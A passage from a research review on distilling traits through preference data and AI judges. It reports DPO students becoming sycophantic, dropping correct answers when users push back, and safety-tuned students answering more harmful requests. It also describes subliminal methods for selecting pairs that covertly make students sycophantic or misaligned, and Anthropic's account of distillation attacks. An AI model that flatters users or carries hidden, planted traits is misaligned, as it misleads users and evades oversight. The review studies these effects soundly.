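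These results fit the shortcut explanation but don't establish it. Single-pair labels may also be easier to learn because a 32B model nearly always writes a better response than a 0.6B model, while a judge's ranking of two similar responses is noisy. Curci and colleagues assume that the difference in quality is the same in both datasets, although the responses are different. They don't report how well their classifier separates the judged data. They also didn't remove the style differences and retrain, which they considered impractical on such a varied dataset.

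Instead, they used more models to write the responses. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and, in each pair, chose the response from the higher tier, without a judge.

| Student | Average single pair | Nine authors, no judge | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
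| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the first three students, using more authors closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap to the judged data. Mixing authors makes each habit a less reliable clue, but it doesn't remove the authorship shortcut. The higher tier always wins, so a student that recognises both authors can still predict every label. Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the winners within each pairing of models so that each model wins as often as it loses, which would remove the shortcut.

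Mixing worked less well for Sun and colleagues, whose student did worse after joint training on several weak pairs than after training on the best single pair. The two findings are compatible, because Curci and colleagues compared their mixture with the average single pair. Their mixture beat the best single pair for only two of the four students.

### Why delta learning worked elsewhere

Geng and colleagues found that data from a single pair of weak models did as well as judged data. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain why the two papers' results differ. The next table shows average changes on the four tests that Curci and colleagues used for OLMo 2 1B (IFEval, TruthfulQA, mathematics problems and GSM8K), although the papers score some of them differently. All three students had been through SFT but not preference training.

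| Student | Single pair | Judged data from many models |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (Geng and colleagues) | +9.3 | +9.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B (Geng and colleagues) | +6.1 | +7.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B (Curci and colleagues, mean of five pairs) | −0.1 | +4.8 |

The papers largely agree about finished chat models. Geng and colleagues' two Llama chat models gained between 0.4 and 1.2 points from weak pairs, and the four students in the nine-author experiment gained between 0.1 and 0.8 from the average single pair. It is unclear why OLMo 2 7B gained so much from a single pair while OLMo 2 1B gained nothing.

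The choice of pairs may be part of the answer. Geng and colleagues' rejected responses came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scores below OLMo 2 7B on most of their benchmarks. In three of Curci and colleagues' five pairs, the rejected model was much better than the student. One of these rejected models, OLMo 2 1B Instruct, is the finished version of the student and scores 67.5 on GSM8K, compared with the student's 51.9. All three pairs lowered the student's average, while the two with Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected model raised it slightly. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that a student gets worse when it learns to avoid responses far better than its own. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the four finished chat models did best on average with the pair that preferred OLMo 2 32B to OLMo 2 1B, even though the rejected model beats all four on GSM8K.

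A small student may also be more likely to learn only surface habits. The students that learned well from single pairs had 7 or 8 billion parameters, including the reasoning models trained by Lee and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues. Training OLMo 2 1B and 7B on identical pairs would show whether size matters.

The authorship shortcut did no measurable harm, at least for the 8B student. Geng and colleagues' student did no better with GPT-4o's labels than with labels based on model size. GPT-4o reversed about a fifth of the size-based labels, so authorship no longer determined the label. If the student had mainly been learning to recognise which model wrote each response, GPT-4o's labels should have helped.

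### A trait that nobody selected

A student can pick up more than formatting from the models that wrote its preference pairs. Blank and colleagues measured sycophantic agreement, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged each correct answer with one of eleven replies such as "Are you sure?". The student was the Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B, a chat model without long chains of reasoning. It changed its answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

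The DPO data contain almost nothing that resembles this situation. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in only 11 examples, and the model never wrongly gives in. A language model judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. The dataset's content should therefore have made the student slightly less sycophantic.

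About half of the pairs are the familiar Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B pairs. In most of the rest, 23 models wrote the responses and GPT-4.1 helped select which responses to use. Training on the judged half alone gave a rate of 21%, while training on the Qwen3 half alone gave 38% (35% in the paper's main text). To test whether the models that wrote the responses caused this difference, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts from the Qwen3 half, had other pairs of models rewrite the responses, and trained a new student on each set. The table shows four pairings in both directions. Before DPO, the student's rate was 12.5%.

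| Chosen over rejected | Rate of chosen model | Rate of rejected model | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama 8B over 1B | 44.9 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| Llama 1B over 8B | 24.2 | 44.9 | 5.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
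| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |

Across 15 pairs, the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen model's rate to the rejected model's rate accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). This agrees with the idealised formula.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because larger models tend to be more sycophantic. The students may have learned to resemble large models in general and become more sycophantic as a side effect. Across all sixteen runs in the paper, including the original pair, whether the larger model wrote the chosen responses accounts for about 59% of the variation. Qwen3 0.6B, which almost never changes its answer, also strongly influences the result. In the ten runs without it, R-squared falls to about 0.2.

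The OLMo 2 pair best tests whether the student's sycophancy depends on the preferred model's sycophancy or its size, because the smaller model is the more sycophantic one. Preferring the 7B model's responses raised the student's sycophancy rate, while preferring the 32B model's left it about where it started, so the preferred model's sycophancy mattered rather than its size. In the Qwen3 14B and 4B pair, however, preferring the 14B model's responses doubled the student's rate, even though the 14B model is slightly less sycophantic. The models that wrote the pairs clearly matter, but their own sycophancy rates explain only part of what the student learns.

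Plain imitation can't explain the rise either. The teacher, Qwen3 32B, changes its answer 13.6% of the time, almost the same as the student before DPO, so copying it perfectly would hardly have changed the student's rate. Instead, the student ended at nearly three times the teacher's rate. SFT on the chosen responses of the whole dataset raised the rate to 21.3%, less than half of the rise from DPO, while six other losses that use rejected responses brought it to between 32% and 45%. The student seems to have learned the direction in which Qwen3 32B differs from Qwen3 0.6B and moved further in that direction than the teacher, much as the student in the bold-heading experiment did.

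Using many models to write the responses and a judge to compare them may avoid the problem. The official Tülu 3 model's rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO on judged responses. When Blank and colleagues trained the same student on Qwen3 32B and 0.6B responses to the same prompts, its rate rose to 27.0%. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked most strongly to the behaviour left the rate about as high, and it took about 75,000 random pairs to produce the full effect. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, which would be expected if it comes from the models' general way of writing.

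### Safer responses that made students less safe

A student's trait can also move away from the teacher's. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. In one arm, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the student wrote the rejected one. In another, the student wrote several responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst. In a third, the reward model picked from the responses of eleven models, including GPT-4o. The table shows the share of 100 harmful test requests that the trained students fully answered, with GPT-4o as the evaluator.

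| Student | GPT-4o over student | Best over worst of eleven models | Best over worst of student's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

When the researchers built pairs in these ways from general prompts, the students' average scores on general benchmarks were nearly identical, so those benchmarks would not have revealed a problem.

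The students did not become safe, as they should have if they had copied GPT-4o's responses to harmful requests, which are presumably safer than a 7B model's. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier separated GPT-4o's responses from the student's almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the students learned superficial differences between the two models' responses. To find out which differences, they tested similar pairs whose chosen responses came from the original dataset. Matching the average length of the responses changed the share of harmful answers from 51% to 49%, cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60%, and matching the responses' relevance to the prompt gave 53%. So if the students relied on a superficial difference, it was something other than these three.

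The comparison between GPT-4o's responses and the student's own also changes both who wrote the responses and how they were labeled. In the GPT-4o arm, authorship alone determined the label, whereas in the other arm the reward model compared the responses. The middle column helps separate these effects because it includes responses from GPT-4o and other strong models but uses a reward model to rank them. Most of the harm disappears there, so the fixed link between author and label seems to do more harm than the presence of outside text. Another possible cause is displacement, which also made Razin and colleagues' student refuse less often after training on refusals.

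### Using a trait as a tracer

In Blank and colleagues' experiment, every run used the same prompts and starting student, and no judge compared the responses. Only the models that wrote the responses changed, so the differences in sycophancy must have come from their text. This is direct evidence of transfer from the teachers, which benchmark scores can't provide. An unlabelled trait can therefore be used to trace transfer from teacher to student.

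Judges can pass on traits too, so tracing a trait to the model that wrote the pairs requires a setup without a judge. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write sequences of numbers. They told a second copy that it loved cats and used its probabilities to select the chosen and rejected sequences. DPO on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points over a control run, and swapping the labels lowered it by 7.9 points. The student had written all the text, and none of it mentioned animals. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found the same kind of transfer when a student learned from a judge's scores, in 17 of 46 combinations of student, judge setup, text type and animals. These effects were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about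 7%, and the researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

A developer can also select ordinary preference pairs so that they carry a trait. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that gives a model a system prompt describing a trait, then keeps the pairs for which the prompt most increases the model's preference for the chosen response. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this method to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, and DPO on them made students more sycophantic or misaligned than DPO on random pairs did. Anyone using a tracer therefore needs to know how the pairs were selected as well as who wrote them.

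A student could learn a great deal from an unrelated teacher without picking up the trait that the experimenter measures, so a missing trait is weak evidence that the student learned little. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. When student and teacher started as the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than any control student. When the two had different architectures, only 14% did.

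It would be cleaner to give the teacher a known trait than to look for one it already has. An experimenter could fine-tune two copies of a teacher to have different harmless preferences, have each copy write the chosen responses to the same prompts, and train one student on each set. Since the copies are otherwise equally capable, any difference between the students' preferences would measure transfer without confounding sycophancy with model size. The experiment would not measure how much of a benchmark gain also transferred from the teacher. The official Tülu 3 data improved its student's benchmark average while making it less sycophantic, so capability and a trait don't have to increase together.

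## The stronger model as judge rather than author

When a stronger model only ranks the student's own responses, the student has no outside text to imitate. It may still come to resemble the stronger model, because that model's rankings determine which responses count as better.

### Whether a judge's rankings are distillation

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) write in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that training a reward model on a language model's rankings "can be viewed as a form of model distillation". The reward model learns to reproduce the judge's preferences, including its mistakes, and the student learns to satisfy those preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human would prefer a response with the probability that a model would. A biased judge therefore changes the goal of training.

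A slight bias in the judge can have a large effect on the student. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good responses 62% of the time, which corresponds to an extra reward of 0.5 for length. With $\beta = 0.1$, training to the optimum multiplies the student's odds of writing the longer response by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 150.

The student learns the judge's preferences this way, though, and these can differ from how the judge writes. The end point of training on judged pairs depends on the judge's reward but not on its output distribution. A judge also can't supply a response that the student never writes, as Sharma and colleagues' toy problem illustrated.

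For one kind of judge, the distinction between taste and writing disappears. Let $p_J(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the judge would itself write $y$, and suppose its reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log p_J(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the end point is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $p_J/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is $p_J$, so the student becomes a copy of the judge without training on any of the judge's text. Real judges usually follow written instructions, so their preferences probably only partly match their own writing.

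An experimenter could estimate how much of a judge's writing style passes to a student through rankings by having two judges rank the same student responses, then training one copy of the student on each set of rankings. The judges should agree with human raters equally often but write differently. If each trained student ended up closer to its own judge's output distribution than to the other judge's, the rankings would have transferred writing style as well as a standard of quality.

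### How much a ranking can carry

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and less if the student could have predicted it. A label that the student can predict 80% of the time carries 0.72 bits on average. At one bit each, choices for all 271,409 pairs in the Tülu 3 data would fit into 34 kilobytes. Picking the best of 64 responses gives up to six bits. Lee, Phatale and colleagues got somewhat more information from their judges by recording the probability that the judge gave to each option, rather than only its choice. They averaged these probabilities over both orders of presentation because judges, especially small ones, tend to favour one position.

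A response written by the stronger model can carry far more information than its preference between two responses. If the student's surprisal averages half a bit per token, a 500-token response carries 250 bits. That number is an upper limit on what the student can learn from the response, but it doesn't measure how useful the information is, since most of those bits concern wording. The few bits from each ranked pair can also add up, as when rankings of number sequences passed on a preference for cats.

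*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, draws the same contrast between one reward per response and a teacher's score for every token. Token scores provide more information as a response gets longer, but a single reward does not. The company's researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. With a score for every token, the copy reached its teacher's level in under 10 updates, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. It also helped that reinforcement learning had already found a good strategy, so the copy didn't have to search for one.

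### Judges no stronger than the student

If gains from a judge depend on its superior knowledge, they should vanish when the judge is no more capable than the student. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early step towards testing this. It replaced human labels for harmlessness with comparisons made by a language model guided by written principles. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as good as or better than one trained with human feedback on harmlessness. In the same paper, larger models identified harms better, and writing out their reasoning first helped. The judge's contribution is hard to isolate because training also included human labels for helpfulness and a stage in which the model revised its own responses.

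Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran a more direct test at Google. Their student was the smallest PaLM 2 model (XS), fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts, and the judge was either the large version (L) or an XS model. They trained reward models on the judges' rankings and used them to train the student by reinforcement learning. Human evaluators compared the student's summaries from before and after this training.

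| Source of the feedback | Agreement with human choices | Wins against the untrained student |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 73% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 71% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 68% |
| PaLM 2 XS, scoring each response directly | – | 74% |

The small judge agreed with humans far less often than the large one, but the student trained with its feedback did nearly as well as the large judge's student, and the 3-point difference was not statistically significant. On helpful dialogue, the judge was exactly the same model as the untrained student, and humans still preferred the trained student 66% of the time.

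These results are good evidence that a student can gain from rankings without a stronger model as either author or judge. The evaluators were people, so a bias shared by judge and evaluator can't explain the gains. The trained students wrote longer responses, but they still scored higher after a correction for length. The evidence still lacks a control run with random rewards.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated self-judging over several rounds. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of how to score a response. For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. They used DPO on the best and worst of the four to train the next model, which wrote and scored the data for another round. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then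 20.4%.

Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, and comparisons by Claude 2 determined when each run stopped, but neither model gave the student much text or information. The judging examples came from human rankings, so the process began with some human preference data. The method barely helped with mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that it mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

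They also found that the model became a better judge from round to round. But when *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the method with a control for length, the model's agreement with human rankings fell from 63.0% to 61.5% over four rounds. The paper's own method also trains the model to evaluate its judgments. With this training, agreement rose from 57.7% to 66.6% in the second round but fell to 63.0% by the fourth. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, warns that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of feedback and lets the student exploit its errors. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness in mathematics by having the model judge single steps of a solution, which also gives more than one verdict per response.

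A model's judgments of its own responses can improve it without any new information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the simplest version, in which the reward is the response's log-probability under the current student. Putting that reward into the formula for the end point gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

which makes likely responses likelier. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the student gives the right one 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, that rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. If the student starts at 40%, it falls to 31% after one round. Self-judging of this kind helps on questions where the student is usually right and hurts on the rest. Shao and colleagues' large gain from rewarding the most common answer probably worked in a similar way.

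### When judging is easier than writing

A judge only has to follow a solution that is already written down, not find one. It can also write out its reasoning before deciding. With the basic instructions used by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, this raised agreement with humans on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Comparing two responses only requires noticing what makes one better, so a judge can rank two proofs correctly after spotting a single false step.

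Judging is also less sensitive to random errors. A judge that is right 62.7% of the time favours the better response by odds of 1.7 to 1, and one that is right 78% of the time by 3.5 to 1. Both push the student in the right direction on average, and with enough pairs, a lower $\beta$ can make up for the weaker signal. Systematic errors don't average out. A judge that lacks a fact can't distinguish it from a confidently stated falsehood, and if it shares the student's misconception, it will reward the mistake every time.

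A model that writes good responses can still be a bad judge of another model's responses. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorted an untrained student's responses by the average score a teacher gave their tokens. With Qwen3-4B as teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as student, the highest-scoring responses were the longest and most repetitive, and were almost never correct. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and none of the teacher's own responses.

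The likely reason is that once a text begins to repeat itself, it is easy to continue, so the teacher gives each further repetition a high probability even though it would rarely have started repeating itself. Cui, Yan and colleagues saw similar failures with teachers of 8 and 30 billion parameters, so using a stronger teacher did not prevent them. Ignoring responses that hit the limit raised average accuracy on four mathematics competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had been through SFT, and so rarely wrote repetitive text, raised it to 16.4%.

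### A score for every token

On-policy distillation falls between writing and judging, because the teacher scores every token of the student's own response. With $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) - \log p_T(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. Each term is the token score from the earlier discussion with its sign reversed. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from student to teacher, called the reverse KL in this setting, and it reaches zero only when the student writes exactly as the teacher would. Minimising it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$ and the reward of the copying judge described above. So the goal is pure distillation, but the student can pursue it only through responses that it already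 writes.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the method with a trick question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is zero, because they melt, but a 4B student treated the question as arithmetic. Suppose the student has a 90% probability of starting to calculate and a 10% probability of mentioning the hot pan, while the teacher's probabilities are 20% and 80%. Starting to calculate then scores $\log(0.2/0.9) = -1.5$, and mentioning the pan scores $\log(0.8/0.1) = 2.1$. Once the calculation is under way, both models assign similar probabilities to the next steps, so the scores stay near zero. In the real example, a 235B teacher penalised the tokens that started the wrong phrases but not the wrong final answer.

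The teacher can be an earlier version of the student. After Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B partly on company documents, the model's score on questions about those documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its IFEval score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B brought IFEval back to 83%. The score on the document questions also rose, to 41%, a gain the student can't have copied from a teacher that scores 18%.

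Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, use one model as both teacher and student, and show the teacher extra material, such as a reference solution. They always label the teacher's response as chosen and the student's as rejected. They report better average results on mathematics and tool use than comparable methods. They describe the target as the teacher's distribution reweighted by a hidden reward, which would make the target better than the teacher. However, the procedure does not measure that reward, and as with SPIN, the ideal outcome seems to be copying.

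On-policy distillation also allows a direct comparison between the roles of author and judge. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained students on the same teacher's probabilities for every token and varied only whether the student or the teacher generated the text. Averaged over medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, the best setting reached 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's, so on these tasks the teacher's text added almost nothing to its token probabilities. On a harder version of the arithmetic puzzle, students trained on their own text scored 10% to 15% higher than those trained on the teacher's.

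Who wrote the training text had a clearer effect on style. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students that trained on their own text with the reverse KL mostly kept answering in English. Students in the other settings switched almost completely to Spanish. An experiment that uses language to detect transfer could therefore miss much of the transfer from a teacher that only scores text.

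### Skills, facts and small corrections

Token scores don't transfer everything equally well. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* separates skills from facts using random tables of digits. Each fact is a table whose entries can't be deduced. The skill is combining several lookups in a branching order after practising only straight chains. One teacher learned extra tables and another the branching order. In the control runs, the teacher was an unchanged copy of the student, so its scores contained nothing new.

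Averaged over four models, students of the skilled teacher solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns they had never seen, compared with 0.7% in the control. Students of the teacher with extra facts got only 13.1% of single lookups right, and 0.5% of problems that chained several new facts.

The cause is the direction of the divergence. The forward KL averages over the tokens that the teacher would write, rather than those that the student writes. Switching to it raised factual recall from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B, although the students still wrote all the text. Piskorz and colleagues derive the size of the update in each case. Suppose the student gives the correct word a probability of 0.01%, the teacher gives it 80%, and there is one alternative. The forward KL pushes the correct word up with a strength of 0.8, the difference between the two probabilities.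 Under the reverse KL, the student's own probability multiplies the push, which comes to about 0.001, so a student that doesn't know a fact receives almost no correction.

The paper found the same pattern outside the synthetic tasks, though less clearly. On 809 questions about events of 2026, the student of a teacher that scored 84.6% fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. On 201 competition mathematics problems, the student of a teacher that scored 43.8% rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems. The student of the teacher from the events questions also solved four more mathematics problems than before, even though that teacher was worse at mathematics than the untrained student. Ding and Zhang's runs with constant scores suggest that some gains of this kind may not need a teacher.

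Cui, Yan and colleagues doubt that on-policy distillation extends what a student can do. In their successful runs, the teachers were versions of the student trained with reinforcement learning. Distilling from one of these teachers raised the student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's own 39.3%. But the untrained student, given up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, solved 73 problems at least once, including all 65 that the trained student solved.

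That comparison was uneven, since only the untrained student got more than 256 attempts. A problem that a student solves once in a thousand attempts is also out of reach for most practical purposes. The choice of teacher may explain the conflict with the synthetic results. A teacher made by training the student with reinforcement learning probably had few methods that the student lacked, while the synthetic teacher had a skill that its student almost entirely lacked. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that a higher-scoring teacher isn't enough, and that the teacher must offer capabilities the student hasn't met in training and reason in a compatible way.

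*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* examines the teacher's advantage within individual responses. The most likely next token differed between the student, Qwen3-1.7B, and its 4B teacher at 14% of positions. On problems that the student had always failed, replacing one of its tokens with the teacher's raised the chance of success by only 1.4 percentage points. Making about 408 such replacements per response, without any training, raised accuracy on a random set of problems from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. With only about 25 replacements, accuracy was 18 points higher when they were made where the two models' distributions differed most than when they were made at random positions.

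At about 63% of the disagreements, the teacher's preferred token was already the student's second or third choice. Much of the teacher's advantage therefore comes from many small choices among words that were already likely under the student, which explains how scores alone can transfer so much. If each correction carries a bit or two, 408 of them carry several hundred bits, while a ranking of two whole responses carries one.

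Training captured only part of this. By the end of on-policy distillation, the student had adopted the teacher's preference at 35.5% of the original disagreements, but new disagreements had appeared elsewhere. When the teacher's token was outside the student's top 16 candidates, the student adopted it only 14.6% of the time, even though replacing a single token helped most at these positions. Accuracy also didn't reliably rise with agreement.

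### Claude as author and grader

The difference between using a stronger model as judge and using it as author was also central to a dispute between AI companies in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting the abilities of its model Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

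In Anthropic's account, DeepSeek used Claude as both author and grader. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished response, which would make Claude a teacher. It also gave Claude grading tasks with a written rubric, which Anthropic says made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges served each purpose. It also mentions using Claude to generate the tasks on which a student model practises.

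Open post-training recipes commonly use a stronger model to grade responses, as UltraFeedback does with GPT-4. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used, but objects to the use of false accounts and the breach of its terms. Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins.

How much the data contributed to the rival models is in dispute. Anthropic argues that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and rejects the view that they advanced through innovation despite American export controls on chips. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, likewise argues that China's apparent efficiency gains didn't come from engineering alone. It reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had harvested outputs from OpenAI's models too. Anthropic and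 OpenAI compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic is using its argument to defend export controls that it supports.

The published numbers allow only a rough check. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than the preference pairs used for Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. If every exchange had produced a grade from 1 to 10, the grades would contain at most about 60 kilobytes of information, although a developer could train a reward model on them and use it to score millions of responses. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are more than five times the number of examples in Olmo 3's SFT stage for reasoning. That much data could plausibly have shaped a model's coding ability, which Anthropic says MiniMax was targeting.

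The volume of requests doesn't show that Claude's outputs improved the models, however, since students have got worse after SFT on a stronger model's text. Anthropic cites account and request records but reports no measurement of how much any model improved. Training the same model with and without Claude's outputs would settle the question, but only the three developers have the data to do it. Outsiders could look for Claude's habits in the released models, but they would detect training on Claude's written responses more easily than training on its grades, because a student that learned from grades would have written all its training text itself.

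## Evaluations that reward resemblance to the teacher

A student that copies its teacher's style can score higher without giving better answers if the evaluator favors that style. This is most likely when the evaluator is the teacher or a closely related model. Readers can then mistake the reported gain for preference learning when it is mostly imitation.

### Evaluators related to the teacher

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an evaluator can be related to the model that wrote the training data. They can be the same model, one can descend from the other through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs, or both can belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do.

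To measure the resulting bias, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of each student on each teacher's answers. The students were the pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, which had no earlier post-training on other models' text. The fine-tuned students answered the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and the three teachers compared the students' answers.

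One of these comparisons was between a Mistral student taught by GPT-4o and one taught by Gemini, on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the time with GPT-4o as evaluator and 36.8% with Gemini as evaluator, so each student won when its own teacher was the evaluator.

Let $W_{i,j}$ be the win rate that evaluator $j$ gives to the student taught by $i$. The preference leakage score for two teachers $i$ and $j$ is

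$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{i,i}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{j,j}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

where $\bar W_i$ is the average of the two evaluators' win rates for student $i$. The example above gives 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference between the two evaluators' win rates, here 18.3 points. The table averages the scores over both benchmarks.

| Teachers, who also evaluate | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
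|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Only the pairs with Gemini show a large bias, so relatedness doesn't always produce one. The score can't show which of two disagreeing evaluators is biased, so three people compared answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Compared with their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least.

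Li and colleagues then had the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini each write the training data for a second Mistral student, which the original teacher evaluated. The score was still 19.3% to 22.3%, so the bias was almost as strong after an extra generation. The score fell to 8.9% when models closely related to the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) evaluated the first students, and to 2.8% when older related models did.

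Those students were all trained with SFT. With DPO, the score was only 5.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini apparently just ranked the responses in the DPO runs, which would fit the earlier finding that students pick up a model's style more easily from its text than from its judgments.

One test is to score the student again with an evaluator from an unrelated model family. If the gain shrinks, part of it probably came from resemblance to the teacher, which is a form of distillation. The test can mislead because the second evaluator may also have been trained on the teacher's outputs, which developers rarely disclose. The gain may also shrink because the second evaluator is worse at judging quality.

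In Geng and colleagues' main experiment, the evaluator was GPT-4, which judges AlpacaEval 2, and the teachers were Qwen models, which wrote the preference pairs. Because these models come from different families, a family resemblance between evaluator and teacher can't explain the student's large gain on that benchmark, unless Qwen had picked up GPT-4's style.

### Why evaluators favour their own family

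Family bias is hard to measure because a judge from a strong family has good reason to prefer its family's answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families answer 194 prompts, and had a judge from each family compare every pair of answers in both orders. No judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge supported its own family 16.0 points more than it supported the others, while the Yi judge supported its own 0.4 points less. These differences mostly reflected the quality of the answers, since Qwen's were the best and Yi's the worst.

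Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and compared judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three. Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Every judge supported its own family's answers more than the other judges did, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). Adding human verdicts as a measure of quality didn't reduce the effect.

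Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference cut the estimated family effect by 61%, although this correlation doesn't prove the cause. If evaluators do reward text to which they assign high probability, the problem for attribution is serious. Distillation makes the student's text more probable under the teacher, so the teacher's scores would partly measure distillation.

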